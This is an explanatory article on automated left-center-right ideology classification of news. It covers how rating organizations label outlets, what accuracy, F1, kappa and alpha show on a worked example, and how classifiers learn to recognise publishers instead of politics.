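# Automated political-ideology classification of news and social media: what accuracy figures can and cannot support

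## What is being classified, and how accuracy is calculated

Automated political-ideology classification uses software to assign a political label, usually left, center or right, to a text or to whoever wrote or published it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have worked on the problem since at least the mid-2000s, and several companies now show such labels to people who read the news. A study of a classifier normally reports its accuracy, which is the share of test items on which the program's label matches a reference label fixed beforehand. Raters or researchers choose the reference label by some convention, and the accuracy calculation does not test whether they chose well. Most of the data is American, and left and right are used in their American senses.

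*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) reproduces three articles about reopening after the 2020 coronavirus lockdown from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news. AllSides filed the first, a column headlined "The covid-19 lockdown has served its purpose. It's time to end it.", under right. It filed the second, a ranking of the risks of 14 summer activities from the broadcaster NPR, under center, and the third, a guide to weighing the risk of going out, under left. A classifier receives the text of one such article and returns one of the three labels. The column looks easy to classify, but the two risk guides have nearly the same subject and neither headline takes a side, so whatever separates them must be further down in the text or in knowing who published it.

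### Five things a label could mean

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) draws on the research literature to define ideology as a stable set of ideas that a group shares and applies across many topics. Placing ideology on a left-right line is a convention. *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025) calls the validity of this simple treatment uncertain, but it also found that American observers were largely consistent in where they placed political statements on the line.

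Party preference is different from ideology, and in the United States the two are only loosely related. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that in 2025, 59% of Democrats described their views as liberal and 77% of Republicans described theirs as conservative. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) grouped 10,357 adults by their answers to 30 questions, ignoring party. Roughly 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican fell into groups left of center, and a similar share of Democrats fell into groups on the right. *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (Borelli, 2026) found that only about a quarter of each party's supporters gave themselves and their party the same score on an 11-point scale. The difference matters for classifiers because party is easy to look up and can be used as a label for ideology.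 *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) pooled twelve datasets, two of which labeled text "left" only because it came from Democrats.

Stance is narrower than ideology. It is a position for or against one target, such as a politician or a policy. It is also separate from emotional tone. *Stance Detection* (2023), a practical guide by Burnham, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. A single stance is not enough to identify someone's ideology. The largest group that Kiley and colleagues found, 18% of the public, is liberal on economics, but it is more worried about crime and more favorable to immigration restrictions than the other mostly Democratic groups.

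Slant is a property of the writing itself. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for framing that favors one side. It describes a well-known measurement in which two economists identified phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's, such as "death tax" versus "estate tax", and scored 433 newspapers on their use of them. An outlet can also favor one side through the stories it runs and the space it gives each party, but a program that processes one article at a time cannot detect either. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of this literature, found no precise, unified definition of media bias, though some studies define it for their own purposes. For example, the labelling instructions in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026)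 cover only the author's framing, tone and evaluative language, rated from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right).

Factual reliability is, in principle, separate from bias. Ad Fontes Media, a rating company, puts the two on separate axes of its chart (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*). AllSides refuses to rate accuracy, saying it does not presume to know the truth. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes separate scores for bias and factual reporting, but Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that one-sidedness makes up 10% of the factual score. The score that readers will take as a measure of reliability therefore partly reflects bias.

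"Center" is the least consistently defined of the three labels. Otero and colleagues place content in the middle of their chart for any of four reasons: it argues for a centrist position, it balances partisan positions (possibly extreme ones), it reports facts with little characterization, or it has nothing to do with politics. Baly and colleagues count only the first as center. Under the instructions in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, any article without ideological bias is center. Two classifiers could therefore each label 80% of "center" articles correctly but have detected different things.

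### Units and users

Ideology labels commonly apply to whole news organizations, single articles, online communities such as subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), authors, and single posts. A rating for a whole news organization is called an outlet label. Researchers often copy this label onto everything the outlet publishes, because reading thousands of articles one by one is slow and expensive. The copies are called inherited labels. Posts and people can also inherit labels from the community where they appear.

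Researchers use the labels to measure, for example, whether AI summaries shift the slant of the news. Aggregators, which collect other people's reporting, use them to organize coverage. According to Volf and Simko, Ground News flags "blindspots", political stories that outlets on one side cover far more than outlets on the other. Publishers are customers too. AllSides earns most of its revenue from services to companies such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025), and it offers to audit newsrooms for bias. The editor of AllSides put its audience of ordinary readers at several million a month.

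### How a classifier learns and how researchers test it

Researchers start with articles that already have reference labels and set some aside. The program turns each remaining article into a list of numbers, uses that list to compute a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. At first the output is close to guesswork. After each batch of articles, a training procedure compares the output with the reference labels and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors. Baly and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, in this way, giving it at most 512 words or word fragments of each article.

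Researchers divide the articles set aside into a validation set, which they use to compare different settings of the program, and a test set, which they use to score the finished program. In their main experiment, Baly and colleagues had 22,969 articles for training, 5,098 for validation and 1,200 for testing. How researchers divide the collection makes a large difference. With a random split, articles from the same outlets appear in both training and test data. In a held-out-outlet test, all the test articles come from outlets that are absent from the training data.

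A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can classify articles without this special training. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) instructed such models to classify an article and return only one of the three words. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a fixed instruction with a few worked examples, then compared their answers with the reference labels of 12,000 articles. Testing works the same way for both kinds of system.

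### The scores, on an invented example

Suppose a test set has 100 articles whose reference labels are 30 left, 50 center and 20 right, and two classifiers, A and B, each label all of them. The table below gives a confusion matrix for each classifier, showing how many articles from each reference class it labeled left, center and right.

| Reference label | A: left | A: center | A: right | B: left | B: center | B: right |
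|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (30) | 21 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Center (50) | 5 | 35 | 10 | 2 | 47 | 1 |
| Right (20) | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of articles. A has 21 + 35 + 14 = 70 matches and B has 18 + 47 + 5 = 70, so both score 70%. A program that ignored the text and always answered "center", the most common class, would score 50%. This score is the majority-class baseline.

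Precision for the label "right" is the share of items the program labeled "right" that have the same reference label. A used the label 28 times and matched the reference 14 times, for a precision of 50%. B used it 6 times and matched 5 times, or 83%. Recall is the share of items with the reference label "right" that the program also labeled "right". Of the 20 such articles, A found 14 (70%) and B found 5 (25%). B's "right" labels are therefore usually correct, but B uses the label too rarely to find most of the right articles.

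F1 combines the two scores as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. For the right class, it is 0.58 for A and 0.38 for B. Macro F1 is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, so the small class counts as much as the large one. It is (0.72 + 0.74 + 0.58) ÷ 3 = 0.68 for A and (0.72 + 0.76 + 0.38) ÷ 3 = 0.62 for B. Researchers use macro F1 for this reason when classes are unequal in size, and *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) says it protects against inflated results.

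None of these scores distinguishes a near miss from a reversal. Mean absolute error does. Code left as −1, center as 0 and right as 1, take the distance between prediction and reference for each article, and average. A made 24 errors of one step and 6 of two steps, so its mean error is (24 + 12) ÷ 100 = 0.36. B made 30 errors of one step and no others, which gives 0.30. Lower is better, so here B wins. (The coding assumes that center is equally far from both sides, which someone has to decide.)

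Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement, here the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, pₑ comes from multiplying, class by class, the shares that the two sides gave to that class, and adding up the products. A called 28 articles left, 44 center and 28 right, so pₑ = 0.30 × 0.28 + 0.50 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.36, and κ = (0.70 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64 = 0.53. B called 74 articles center. Chance agreement is then higher, at 0.442, and kappa falls to 0.46. A weighted version of kappa gives half credit for one-step errors, and it nearly closes the gap.

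Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes, so it is common in studies with human raters. For two complete sets of unordered labels, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two as equivalent, but alpha pools both sets of labels before calculating chance disagreement, so the scores can diverge when the program and the reference use the classes in very different proportions.

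| Score | A | B | Always "center" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (unordered) | 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

Which classifier is better depends on its use. A is better for collecting right-leaning articles, since B misses 15 of the 20. B is better for an aggregator that mainly wants to avoid labeling a left-wing article "right", or the reverse, because A makes this mistake six times in a hundred.

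Accuracy alone can hide what a classifier has learned. In the held-out-outlet test of Baly and colleagues, always answering with the most common class gave an accuracy of 41.67%, while an older type of neural network, trained with a method that discourages it from recognizing outlets, scored 40.57%. Yet the network had learned something about all three classes, as shown by its higher macro F1 (40.33 against 19.61, on a scale to 100) and lower mean absolute error (0.69 against 0.92).

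What a score means also depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gets about 50% with two equally common classes and 33% with three, so Volf and Simko warn against comparing programs that recognize "center" with programs that do not. In the test by Kennedy and colleagues, which had three classes of equal size, the best model matched 48.0% of the reference labels. Chance agreement in that design is one third, so kappa is 0.22. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats kappa values above 0.6 as generally acceptable, but James reports that no threshold is universally accepted and that some researchers consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks. Judging political slant is surely a subjective task. A high kappa between two human raters shows only that they apply the labels in the same way, and they may both be making the same mistake.

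### Four assumptions behind a single label

All these scores count matches with the reference label. Treating a match as a fact about someone's politics requires four further assumptions. The first is that views on taxes, immigration and religion can be reduced to a single position between left and right. *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021) observes that much of the computational work makes this reduction. The second is that an outlet's label holds for its articles, a community's for its members, and an article's for all its paragraphs. The third is that a label from one year still fits in the next, although AllSides says in *Media Bias* that its own ratings change over time. The fourth is that the text reveals the position in words that a program can detect without being told who wrote them.

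## How news outlets get a single label

Reference labels for news usually begin as a rating of a whole outlet. Researchers and news apps reuse ratings from American organizations such as AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate outlets in quite different ways.

### Panels, surveys and single reviewers

AllSides rates outlets mainly through its Editorial Review. The panel has six to nine members, with equal numbers from the left, center and right, and each has first rated his or her own politics with the company's quiz. The panelists separately review the outlet's homepage, politics section, recent articles, photos and archived pages up to six months old. Then they meet to discuss their findings and try to persuade each other. Afterwards each panelist gives the outlet a number between −6 (farthest left) and +6 (farthest right). AllSides averages the numbers within each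 political group and then averages the three results. The panel can substitute a different number only if everyone present agrees.

AllSides deliberately uses no scoring rubric. Suppose an article has a neutral photo, scored 0 on a ten-point bias scale, and a heavily slanted headline, scored 8. A rubric that averages the two would give the article a 4, or moderate bias, though most people would say the headline matters more than the photo. AllSides openly relies on subjective judgment instead, writing that "there is no 'accurate' measure of media bias."

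In its other main method, the Blind Bias Survey, ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles on an 11-point scale after AllSides has removed the branding. In 2023, for instance, 735 people rated AllSides itself. AllSides concedes that such a survey covers only a small sample of an outlet's work and leaves out the photos. The survey has a clear advantage over the panel, whose members know whose homepage they are looking at and may be influenced by the outlet's reputation. For some outlets, AllSides has used neither method, and a single reviewer has assessed the outlet instead. The company calls this its lowest level of analysis, and it publishes a confidence level beside each rating so that readers can tell the difference.

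Where an outlet has both a panel score and a survey score, AllSides generally averages them, giving newer reviews more weight. A review keeps its full weight for seven months, then drops to 55% at 15 months and 10% at 24. Final scores from −0.99 to +0.99 are labeled Center, scores from 1 to 2.99 on either side are Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores beyond that are Left or Right. Reuters, at −0.8, is Center but only 0.2 from Lean Left. Researchers often merge the five labels into three, which gives an outlet at −1.0 the same label as one at −6 but a different label from Reuters.

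AllSides (2026) has since added a quicker version of the panel. Six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles, which AllSides draws at random from several days of the outlet's homepage. AllSides first used this version in December 2025 on The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative opponents of Donald Trump. The site's rating moved from Lean Right to Left (−3.57), three steps on a five-step scale. Four reviewers rated it Left on average, and the other two, one from the left and one from the center, rated it Lean Left. The reviewers often flagged hostility to the Trump administration, so the new label may reflect a stance toward one politician as much as a view on taxes or health care. Any dataset that applied the old label to Bulwark articles now places them on the opposite side of the scale from AllSides' current rating.

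Ad Fontes Media rates an outlet by scoring its individual articles and shows. It has rated more than 94,600 of them from over 4,770 sources, an average of about 20 per source, and it chooses the pieces that each outlet features most prominently. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Certified Reliable News Sources*, three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, score most articles together in live video sessions. Each analyst gives the article one score for reliability and one for bias. The analysts then compare scores and try to resolve any large differences. If they can't, a second panel rates the article again. The outlet's overall scores are a weighted average of its articles' scores. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) defines left and right by the policy positions of current US elected officials, so the scale shifts when those positions change.

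Reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check read a minimum sample of an outlet's content, and more if the archive is large, the reporting inconsistent or the ownership unclear. They may also consult ownership filings and funding disclosures. AllSides excludes both on principle, so the two could rate an outlet with partisan funders and bland articles differently. Media Bias/Fact Check assigns one of five labels, from left through "least biased" to right. Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, note that the topics used to choose the label, among them immigration and economic policy, come from an American perspective. If an outlet objects to its rating, a different researcher reviews it, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which suggests that one researcher normally assigns the rating.

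The organizations also differ in how often they revise their ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check updates a rating when new information turns up or an outlet changes its practices. Ad Fontes adds articles every weekday, so an outlet's position on the interactive chart can drift without announcement.

### News pages and opinion pages

A newspaper's reporters and its columnists may lean differently, and raters disagree about how to handle this. AllSides often rates them separately. AllSides' *Media Bias Chart* (2019), last updated in November 2026, rates the New York Times' news pages Lean Left and its opinion pages Left. It rates the Wall Street Journal's news pages Center and gives the Washington Post's editorial board a separate rating of Lean Right. The editorial board counts for about 60% of an opinion section's rating, and the individual writers make up the rest.

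Ad Fontes gives each outlet one score covering all its content. It argues in *Fact or Opinion?* that most people credit or blame the whole brand for whatever appears under it. But an average can hide large differences between individual articles or episodes. In a piece published by Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, Ad Fontes explained why its chart placed the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* closer to the middle than the Wall Street Journal. Most of the Journal articles in its sample showed little bias, but several leaned strongly right and pulled the average to the right. Rogan's podcast also had strongly right-leaning episodes, but strongly left-leaning ones offset them. Applying the podcast's overall position to each episode would therefore mislabel the most political ones.

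### How far the raters agree

The founder of Ad Fontes, writing for Poynter, called her analysts' scores "highly consistent" across left, right and center. That is encouraging, but analysts who see one another's scores before they finish will agree more than those who don't.

Agreement between organizations is easier to judge, because they work separately. Rönnback and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check with AllSides on the 293 web domains that both had rated and found the same label on 57%. A researcher who switched from one rater to the other would change the reference label of 43% of these outlets. Some of the mismatches are surely between neighboring classes such as left and left-leaning, and merging those classes could only raise the agreement rate. Even so, improving a classifier cannot make it match both raters on outlets they label differently.

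The same paper also tried a third kind of label, which doesn't require anyone to read the news. An earlier team had scored nearly twenty thousand websites by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans on Twitter shared links to them more. These audience labels matched Media Bias/Fact Check on 46% of the domains that both cover. They classed as "least biased" 32 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as left and 14 that it rates as right. Sharing a link is a doubtful sign of approval, since people also share things they dislike. The labels also depend on who reads an outlet, so it could gain or lose Republican readers and be labeled differently even if its coverage stayed the same.

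### Predicting the label of an outlet

Human ratings cover a few thousand outlets, so researchers have tried to predict the rest. In *Machine-learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022) used only the wording of roughly a million articles from about a hundred newspapers. They measured how well the frequency of particular phrases predicted which newspaper had published an article, then placed newspapers with similar phrasing close together on a two-dimensional map. One dimension agreed well with earlier human left-right ratings, and they interpreted the other as bias for or against the establishment. People still had to decide what the dimensions meant, but the program had no information about which newspapers were left or right, so the agreement is good evidence that the left-right ordering of outlets isn't merely something raters imagine.

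Rönnback and colleagues predicted an outlet's label from the subjects it covers. They used GDELT, a database that tracks news worldwide and tags each article with themes, from immigration to gasoline prices, and with measures of tone. For each outlet and theme, they measured what share of the outlet's English-language articles from 2022 touched on the theme, how long those articles were, whether they carried images or video, and how positive or negative they sounded. They then trained several kinds of model to predict the five-way label from Media Bias/Fact Check.

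| Information given to the model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always "least biased") | 45.4% |
| Tone and wording | 68.9% |
| Number and length of articles, presence of images | 63.0% |
| All of the above | 72.3% |
| All of the above plus Media Bias/Fact Check's other ratings | 76.5% |

An outlet's choice of subjects and the space it gives them are evidently clues to its politics, but they can mislead. The model classified theconservativetreehouse.com, a right-wing site, as left-leaning, largely because the site ran so many articles about hate crime. A count of articles on a theme doesn't show which side they take. Accuracy was lower with the audience labels as the reference, at most 59% against a baseline of 41%.

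The last row of the table is partly circular because Media Bias/Fact Check supplied both the label to be predicted and some of the inputs, including its ratings of each outlet's factual reporting and credibility. Its reviewers decide the label and these ratings while examining the same outlet, and one-sidedness counts toward the factual score. A model that uses "low factuality" to predict "right" has learned something about how the reviewers' judgments are related, but the outlets' actual factuality and ideology may not be related in the same way. Other inputs, such as web traffic and country, do not have this problem.

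The circularity matters more in some comparisons than in others. The best model with the extra ratings was only 4 points more accurate than the best model without them, which still beat the baseline by 27 points. For the neural network alone, though, the ratings raised accuracy by 10 points, from 66.4% to 76.5%. A stronger, practical objection is that Media Bias/Fact Check's other ratings exist only for outlets it has reviewed, and those outlets already have a bias label. For an outlet that nobody has rated, the relevant figure is the 72.3% accuracy achieved without those ratings, and even that assumes that unrated outlets resemble the rated ones.

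Rönnback and colleagues treat human agreement as a realistic upper bound for automatic labels, but their model's 72.3% agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check is higher than the 57% agreement between Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of outlets. The model trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's labels and learned that organization's conventions, while AllSides follows its own. A program can therefore match one rater more often than the two raters match each other, although their disagreement limits how well it can match both.

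### From the outlet to the article

Articles can inherit their labels from the outlet's rating. Machine-learning researchers call this distant supervision, because the person who rated the outlet never saw the article being labeled. Commercial tools rely on such labels too. Freespoke, a search engine that takes its labels from Ad Fontes and AllSides, warns users that a conservative columnist at a liberal publisher will still appear as left-leaning.

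Baly and colleagues give a reason to worry about labeling articles by their outlet. In a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news, entrants had 754,000 articles labeled this way and 1,273 labeled by hand. All the top systems did best when they trained only on the hand-labeled articles.

Baly and colleagues meant their dataset to avoid the problem of giving every article its outlet's label. It has 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, all taken from AllSides, and they describe the labels as manual annotations of individual articles. The article's label differs from its outlet's in 1,080 cases, or 3.11%. They concluded that articles generally match their outlet's label but that many do not. If people really did judge each article separately, the outlet's label was right for about 97% of articles, which is remarkable.

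Chun, Choi and Kwon, in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, describe the same dataset differently. They write that each article received the label AllSides had already given its outlet. If so, the 97% match is not a finding, because the article labels were copied from the outlet labels. The disagreement persists. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, again describes AllSides experts as tagging both outlets and individual articles, and compares language models against the article labels as the human standard.

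AllSides' own documentation mostly supports Chun and colleagues. The company assigns its bias ratings to ["each media outlet or writer"](#) and says in its editorial philosophy that it rates "the perspective of sources". Baly and colleagues attribute the article labels to blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback, which are the methods AllSides uses to rate outlets. AllSides staff put a badge on every article they post, but the badge distinguishes news from analysis, opinion and fact-checks, not left from right. According to AllSides (2026), staff use the outlet ratings to find coverage from each side when they assemble a roundup of three articles on one story.

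The article labels can't all be copied from outlets either, because some don't match their outlet's rating. The most likely explanation is that AllSides also rates opinion sections and individual columnists. One of the three articles that Baly and colleagues reproduce, a column calling for an end to the lockdown, appears under the name of its writer, Marc Thiessen, while the other two appear under the name of an outlet. His column would then carry his own rating rather than the newspaper's. Changes in an outlet's rating over time could explain other mismatches.

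So most of these labels probably came from a rating of the source, which was sometimes a person. It is unclear how each of the 1,080 exceptions arose, or whether AllSides worked differently when it posted the older articles, some of which date from 2012. Until both questions are answered, the 3.11% is only the rate at which two database fields differ, and should not be treated as an estimate of how often an article departs from its outlet's politics.

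### What people see when they read the articles

A better estimate requires people to read articles and label them without relying on the outlet's rating. *The explanation makes sense* includes a small test of this kind. Its 17,166 articles from AllSides are openly labeled by publisher. Two trained researchers independently labeled 60 of the short snippets, 20 each from the left, center and right. They agreed on 91.7% of the snippets (Cohen's kappa 0.87). One matched the outlet's label on 90.0% and the other on 81.7%.

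The two annotators disagreed with each other on 5 snippets. The first differed from the outlet label on 6 snippets and the second on 11. When the annotators agreed, they either both matched the outlet label or both missed it, so the second annotator's 5 extra misses must be the 5 disagreements. That leaves 6 snippets, a tenth of the set, on which both trained annotators chose the same label, which differed from the outlet's.

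A program that read these snippets exactly as the annotators did, and sided with the outlet label whenever they disagreed, would score 90%. To score higher, it would have to match the outlet label where neither annotator could see it in the text. It might do so by detecting real political signals that people miss, or by recognizing the publisher, in which case it could reach 100% without understanding any politics. Accuracy doesn't show which of these happened, so gains above roughly 90% on labels like these are not evidence of better reading. Chun and colleagues report that earlier article classifiers had already passed that level.

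The 90% is only a rough guide. With 60 snippets, sampling error alone gives a range of about 80% to 95%. Snippets in this collection average 77 words, and a full article gives a reader more evidence. But the snippets came from roundups, which AllSides often assembles to show how coverage differs across the spectrum, so the outlet label probably fits them better than it fits an outlet's ordinary output. The 97% from Baly and colleagues, which *The explanation makes sense* uses as a comparison, doesn't help because no annotator in that study was tested.

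Ordinary readers did much worse. The same project showed the snippets to 124 American crowd workers before giving them any help from an AI. Their first answers matched the outlet label 47% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.18. It ranged from −0.15 for stories about Hungary's presidency of the EU Council to 1, or perfect agreement, for those about a UN court ruling on Israeli settlements. Readers had no typical perception of most of these stories, so a classifier's 85% accuracy on such labels does not show how a typical reader would perceive them.

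### The case for outlet labels

Outlet labels are quick to apply, since one lookup labels thousands of articles, and anyone can check the rating and repeat the analysis. *The explanation makes sense* keeps them as its reference even after its own annotators had produced a consensus, and its reasons are sensible. The outlet labels came from outside the research team and were fixed before the experiment, while the consensus would have brought in the team's own idea of where bias begins. Outlet labels also keep the results comparable with earlier work, and the annotators usually agreed with them.

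The errors in the outlet labels did not cancel out, which makes their accuracy on average less useful. Both annotators rated more articles "center" than the outlet labels implied, mainly articles that were largely factual with some selective emphasis. Outlet labels would therefore make a collection of articles look more partisan than trained readers judge it to be. They are safer for comparing two collections than for measuring how partisan either one is, provided that both contain the same kinds of article. Outlet labels can also change. AllSides moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left, so a study that used "the AllSides rating" is repeatable only if it gives the date of the lookup.

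## Why article classifiers can learn the publisher instead of the politics

When nearly every article has the same political label as its outlet, a classifier can score well just by recognizing the outlet. Suppose every Fox News article is labeled "right", and many end with an invitation to get the news "delivered daily to your inbox". Associating that invitation with "right" reduces training errors just as well as associating an argument for lower taxes with it, and is probably easier because the invitation hardly varies between articles.

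A classifier that learns the publisher instead of the politics is an example of shortcut learning, which means relying on rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail when the data change. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, takes the term in this sense from earlier work. In ideology classification, the shortcut is an outlet cue, a piece of text that reveals the publisher without expressing a political view.

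The 2019 SemEval competition on extremely partisan news gave an early sign of this problem, because its best systems did better without the articles that had inherited their labels from publishers. Baly and colleagues describe a propaganda-detection study from the same year in which error rates could rise drastically on articles from sources absent from the training data. The increase was larger for models with more expressive representations of the text, perhaps because they have more ways to recognize a publisher. Neither result shows how much of a left-center-right accuracy figure comes from recognizing the outlet.

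### The same 1,200 articles, tested twice

Baly and colleagues measured this by keeping the test articles fixed and changing the training data. They set aside 100 articles from each of 12 outlets, giving 1,200 test articles. For the held-out-outlet test, they discarded the remaining 5,470 articles from those outlets and trained only on articles from other publishers. For the random split, they added the 5,470 articles to the pool for training and validation, so the training data included other work from the publishers in the test set.

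| Accuracy on the 1,200 test articles | Random split | Held-out-outlet test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.83% | 36.75% |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 66.17% | 32.30% |
| Always guessing the largest class | 41.67% | 41.67% |

BERT's accuracy fell by 43 points, to below that of always guessing the largest class. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.33 to 0.90, close to that baseline's 0.92. The random split provided about 17% more training articles, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop. The researchers had already removed the names of authors and outlets from the text, so BERT must have been using less obvious traces of the publisher.

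They then trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets published an article. It was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always guessing the most common outlet. A program could identify outlets this accurately and give each article the label of the outlet it named. When it named the right outlet, the label would be right about 97% of the time, because few articles in this dataset have a different label from their outlet. When it named the wrong outlet, the label would still be right about a third of the time by luck. Its overall accuracy would be roughly 84%, slightly above the 79.83% BERT scored on the random split. Outlet recognition could therefore account for BERT's whole score, though this doesn't prove that it did.

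The figure for unseen outlets is reported to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. Each of the 12 test outlets accounts for 8.3 percentage points, and the researchers trained each model only once. A different set of 12 outlets might have given 30% or 45%. But a fall of 43 points is equivalent to misclassifying every article from about five of the 12 outlets, so chance in the selection of outlets is unlikely to explain it.

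### Two ways to discourage outlet recognition

Baly and colleagues tried to make the program less dependent on the outlet. Their adversarial method divides it into three parts. An encoder turns the article into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the list to choose left, center or right, and an outlet classifier uses the same list to guess who published the article. The objective to minimize is

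Σ L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ Σ L_m(θ_f, θ_m)

where L_y is the label predictor's error on an article, L_m is the outlet classifier's error, and both sums run over the training articles. The symbols θ_f, θ_y and θ_m stand for the parameters of the encoder, the label predictor and the outlet classifier. Because of the minus sign, the encoder can lower the total by making the outlet harder to guess. Meanwhile the outlet classifier keeps adjusting in order to guess as well as it can, so the encoder has to remove real information about the outlet and can't merely exploit a weak opponent. The number λ sets how much this matters relative to predicting the label. The best value they found between 0 and 1 was 0.7, and it raised BERT's accuracy on the unseen outlets from 36.75% to 46.22%.

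Inherited labels limit this method. If every article had its outlet's label, knowing the outlet would be enough to know the label. A list of numbers with no information about the outlet would then have none about the label, and the label predictor could only guess. Ideally the encoder would drop whatever separates Vox from Politico and keep what they have in common. But the formula penalizes keeping either, since a sign that an article comes from some left-leaning outlet also helps narrow down which one. The method can therefore help only if it leaves in some information about the outlet, so the choice of λ is a compromise.

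Their other method, triplet loss, works on three articles at a time. The anchor is any article. The positive example has the same label as the anchor but a different publisher, and the negative example has a different label but the same publisher. All three are on the same topic. The loss for the triplet is

L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where a, p and n are the lists of numbers for the anchor, positive and negative examples, D is the distance between two lists, and ε is a margin. If the anchor is 3 units from the positive example and 2 from the negative, and the margin is 1, the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and training moves the articles to reduce it. If the distances are 1 and 3, the formula gives −1, the loss is set at zero, and nothing moves. Over many triplets, articles with the same label should gather together whoever published them. After this preparation and the usual training, BERT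 reached 51.41% on the unseen outlets, the best result from the article's text alone.

Each negative example pairs two articles from the same outlet that have different labels. At least one of the two must depart from the outlet's label, and the whole dataset has only 1,080 such articles. The researchers drew 35,017 triplets, so if they followed their definition strictly, each of these exceptions appeared at least 32 times on average. Many of the exceptions are probably by columnists with ratings of their own, so the program may have learned partly what separates particular columnists from the newsrooms that publish them. That is useful but narrower than the difference between left and right. The 5-point gap between the two methods also represents fewer articles than one test outlet contributes.

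### Adding the outlet's followers

The highest score in the paper, 72.00%, came from giving the program more information about the publisher. Baly and colleagues collected the Twitter profiles of up to 1,000 of each outlet's followers, turned each follower's self-description into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists. They attached this average to the article's numbers just before the final prediction.

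| Information given to the program | Accuracy on unseen outlets |
|---|---|
| Article, ordinary training | 36.75% |
| Article, triplet training | 51.41% |
| Followers' profiles only | 62.69% |
| Followers' profiles and article, ordinary training | 63.12% |
| Followers' profiles and article, triplet training | 72.00% |

Every article from an outlet gets the same follower profile, so the profile is also information about the outlet, drawn from its audience. A program given only the profiles has no access to the article text and must give all 100 articles from an outlet the same label, yet it beats the best text-only model by 11 points. Adding the text contributes almost nothing after ordinary training and 9 points after triplet training. Those 9 points are the part of the 72% that depends on what the article says.

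The 72% is still legitimate because the 12 outlets were new to the program, and someone who wants a provisional label for an unrated outlet with a Twitter following could use the method. But the method mostly estimates an outlet's politics from its followers and applies that estimate to its articles. If an article's politics differ from its outlet's, the followers' profiles would push the prediction in the wrong direction.

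### How large the gap is elsewhere

*Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) repeated the comparison on 37,554 articles from 389 news domains. The score fell from 0.749 on a random split to 0.516 on unseen domains, then recovered to 0.685 when the program also received the outlet's Wikipedia page. The collection is nearly the same size as the current release of the Baly dataset, so the two probably overlap, and the result should not count as fully independent confirmation. Baly and colleagues had found Wikipedia pages of little use, and their triplet-trained BERT did slightly worse with them.

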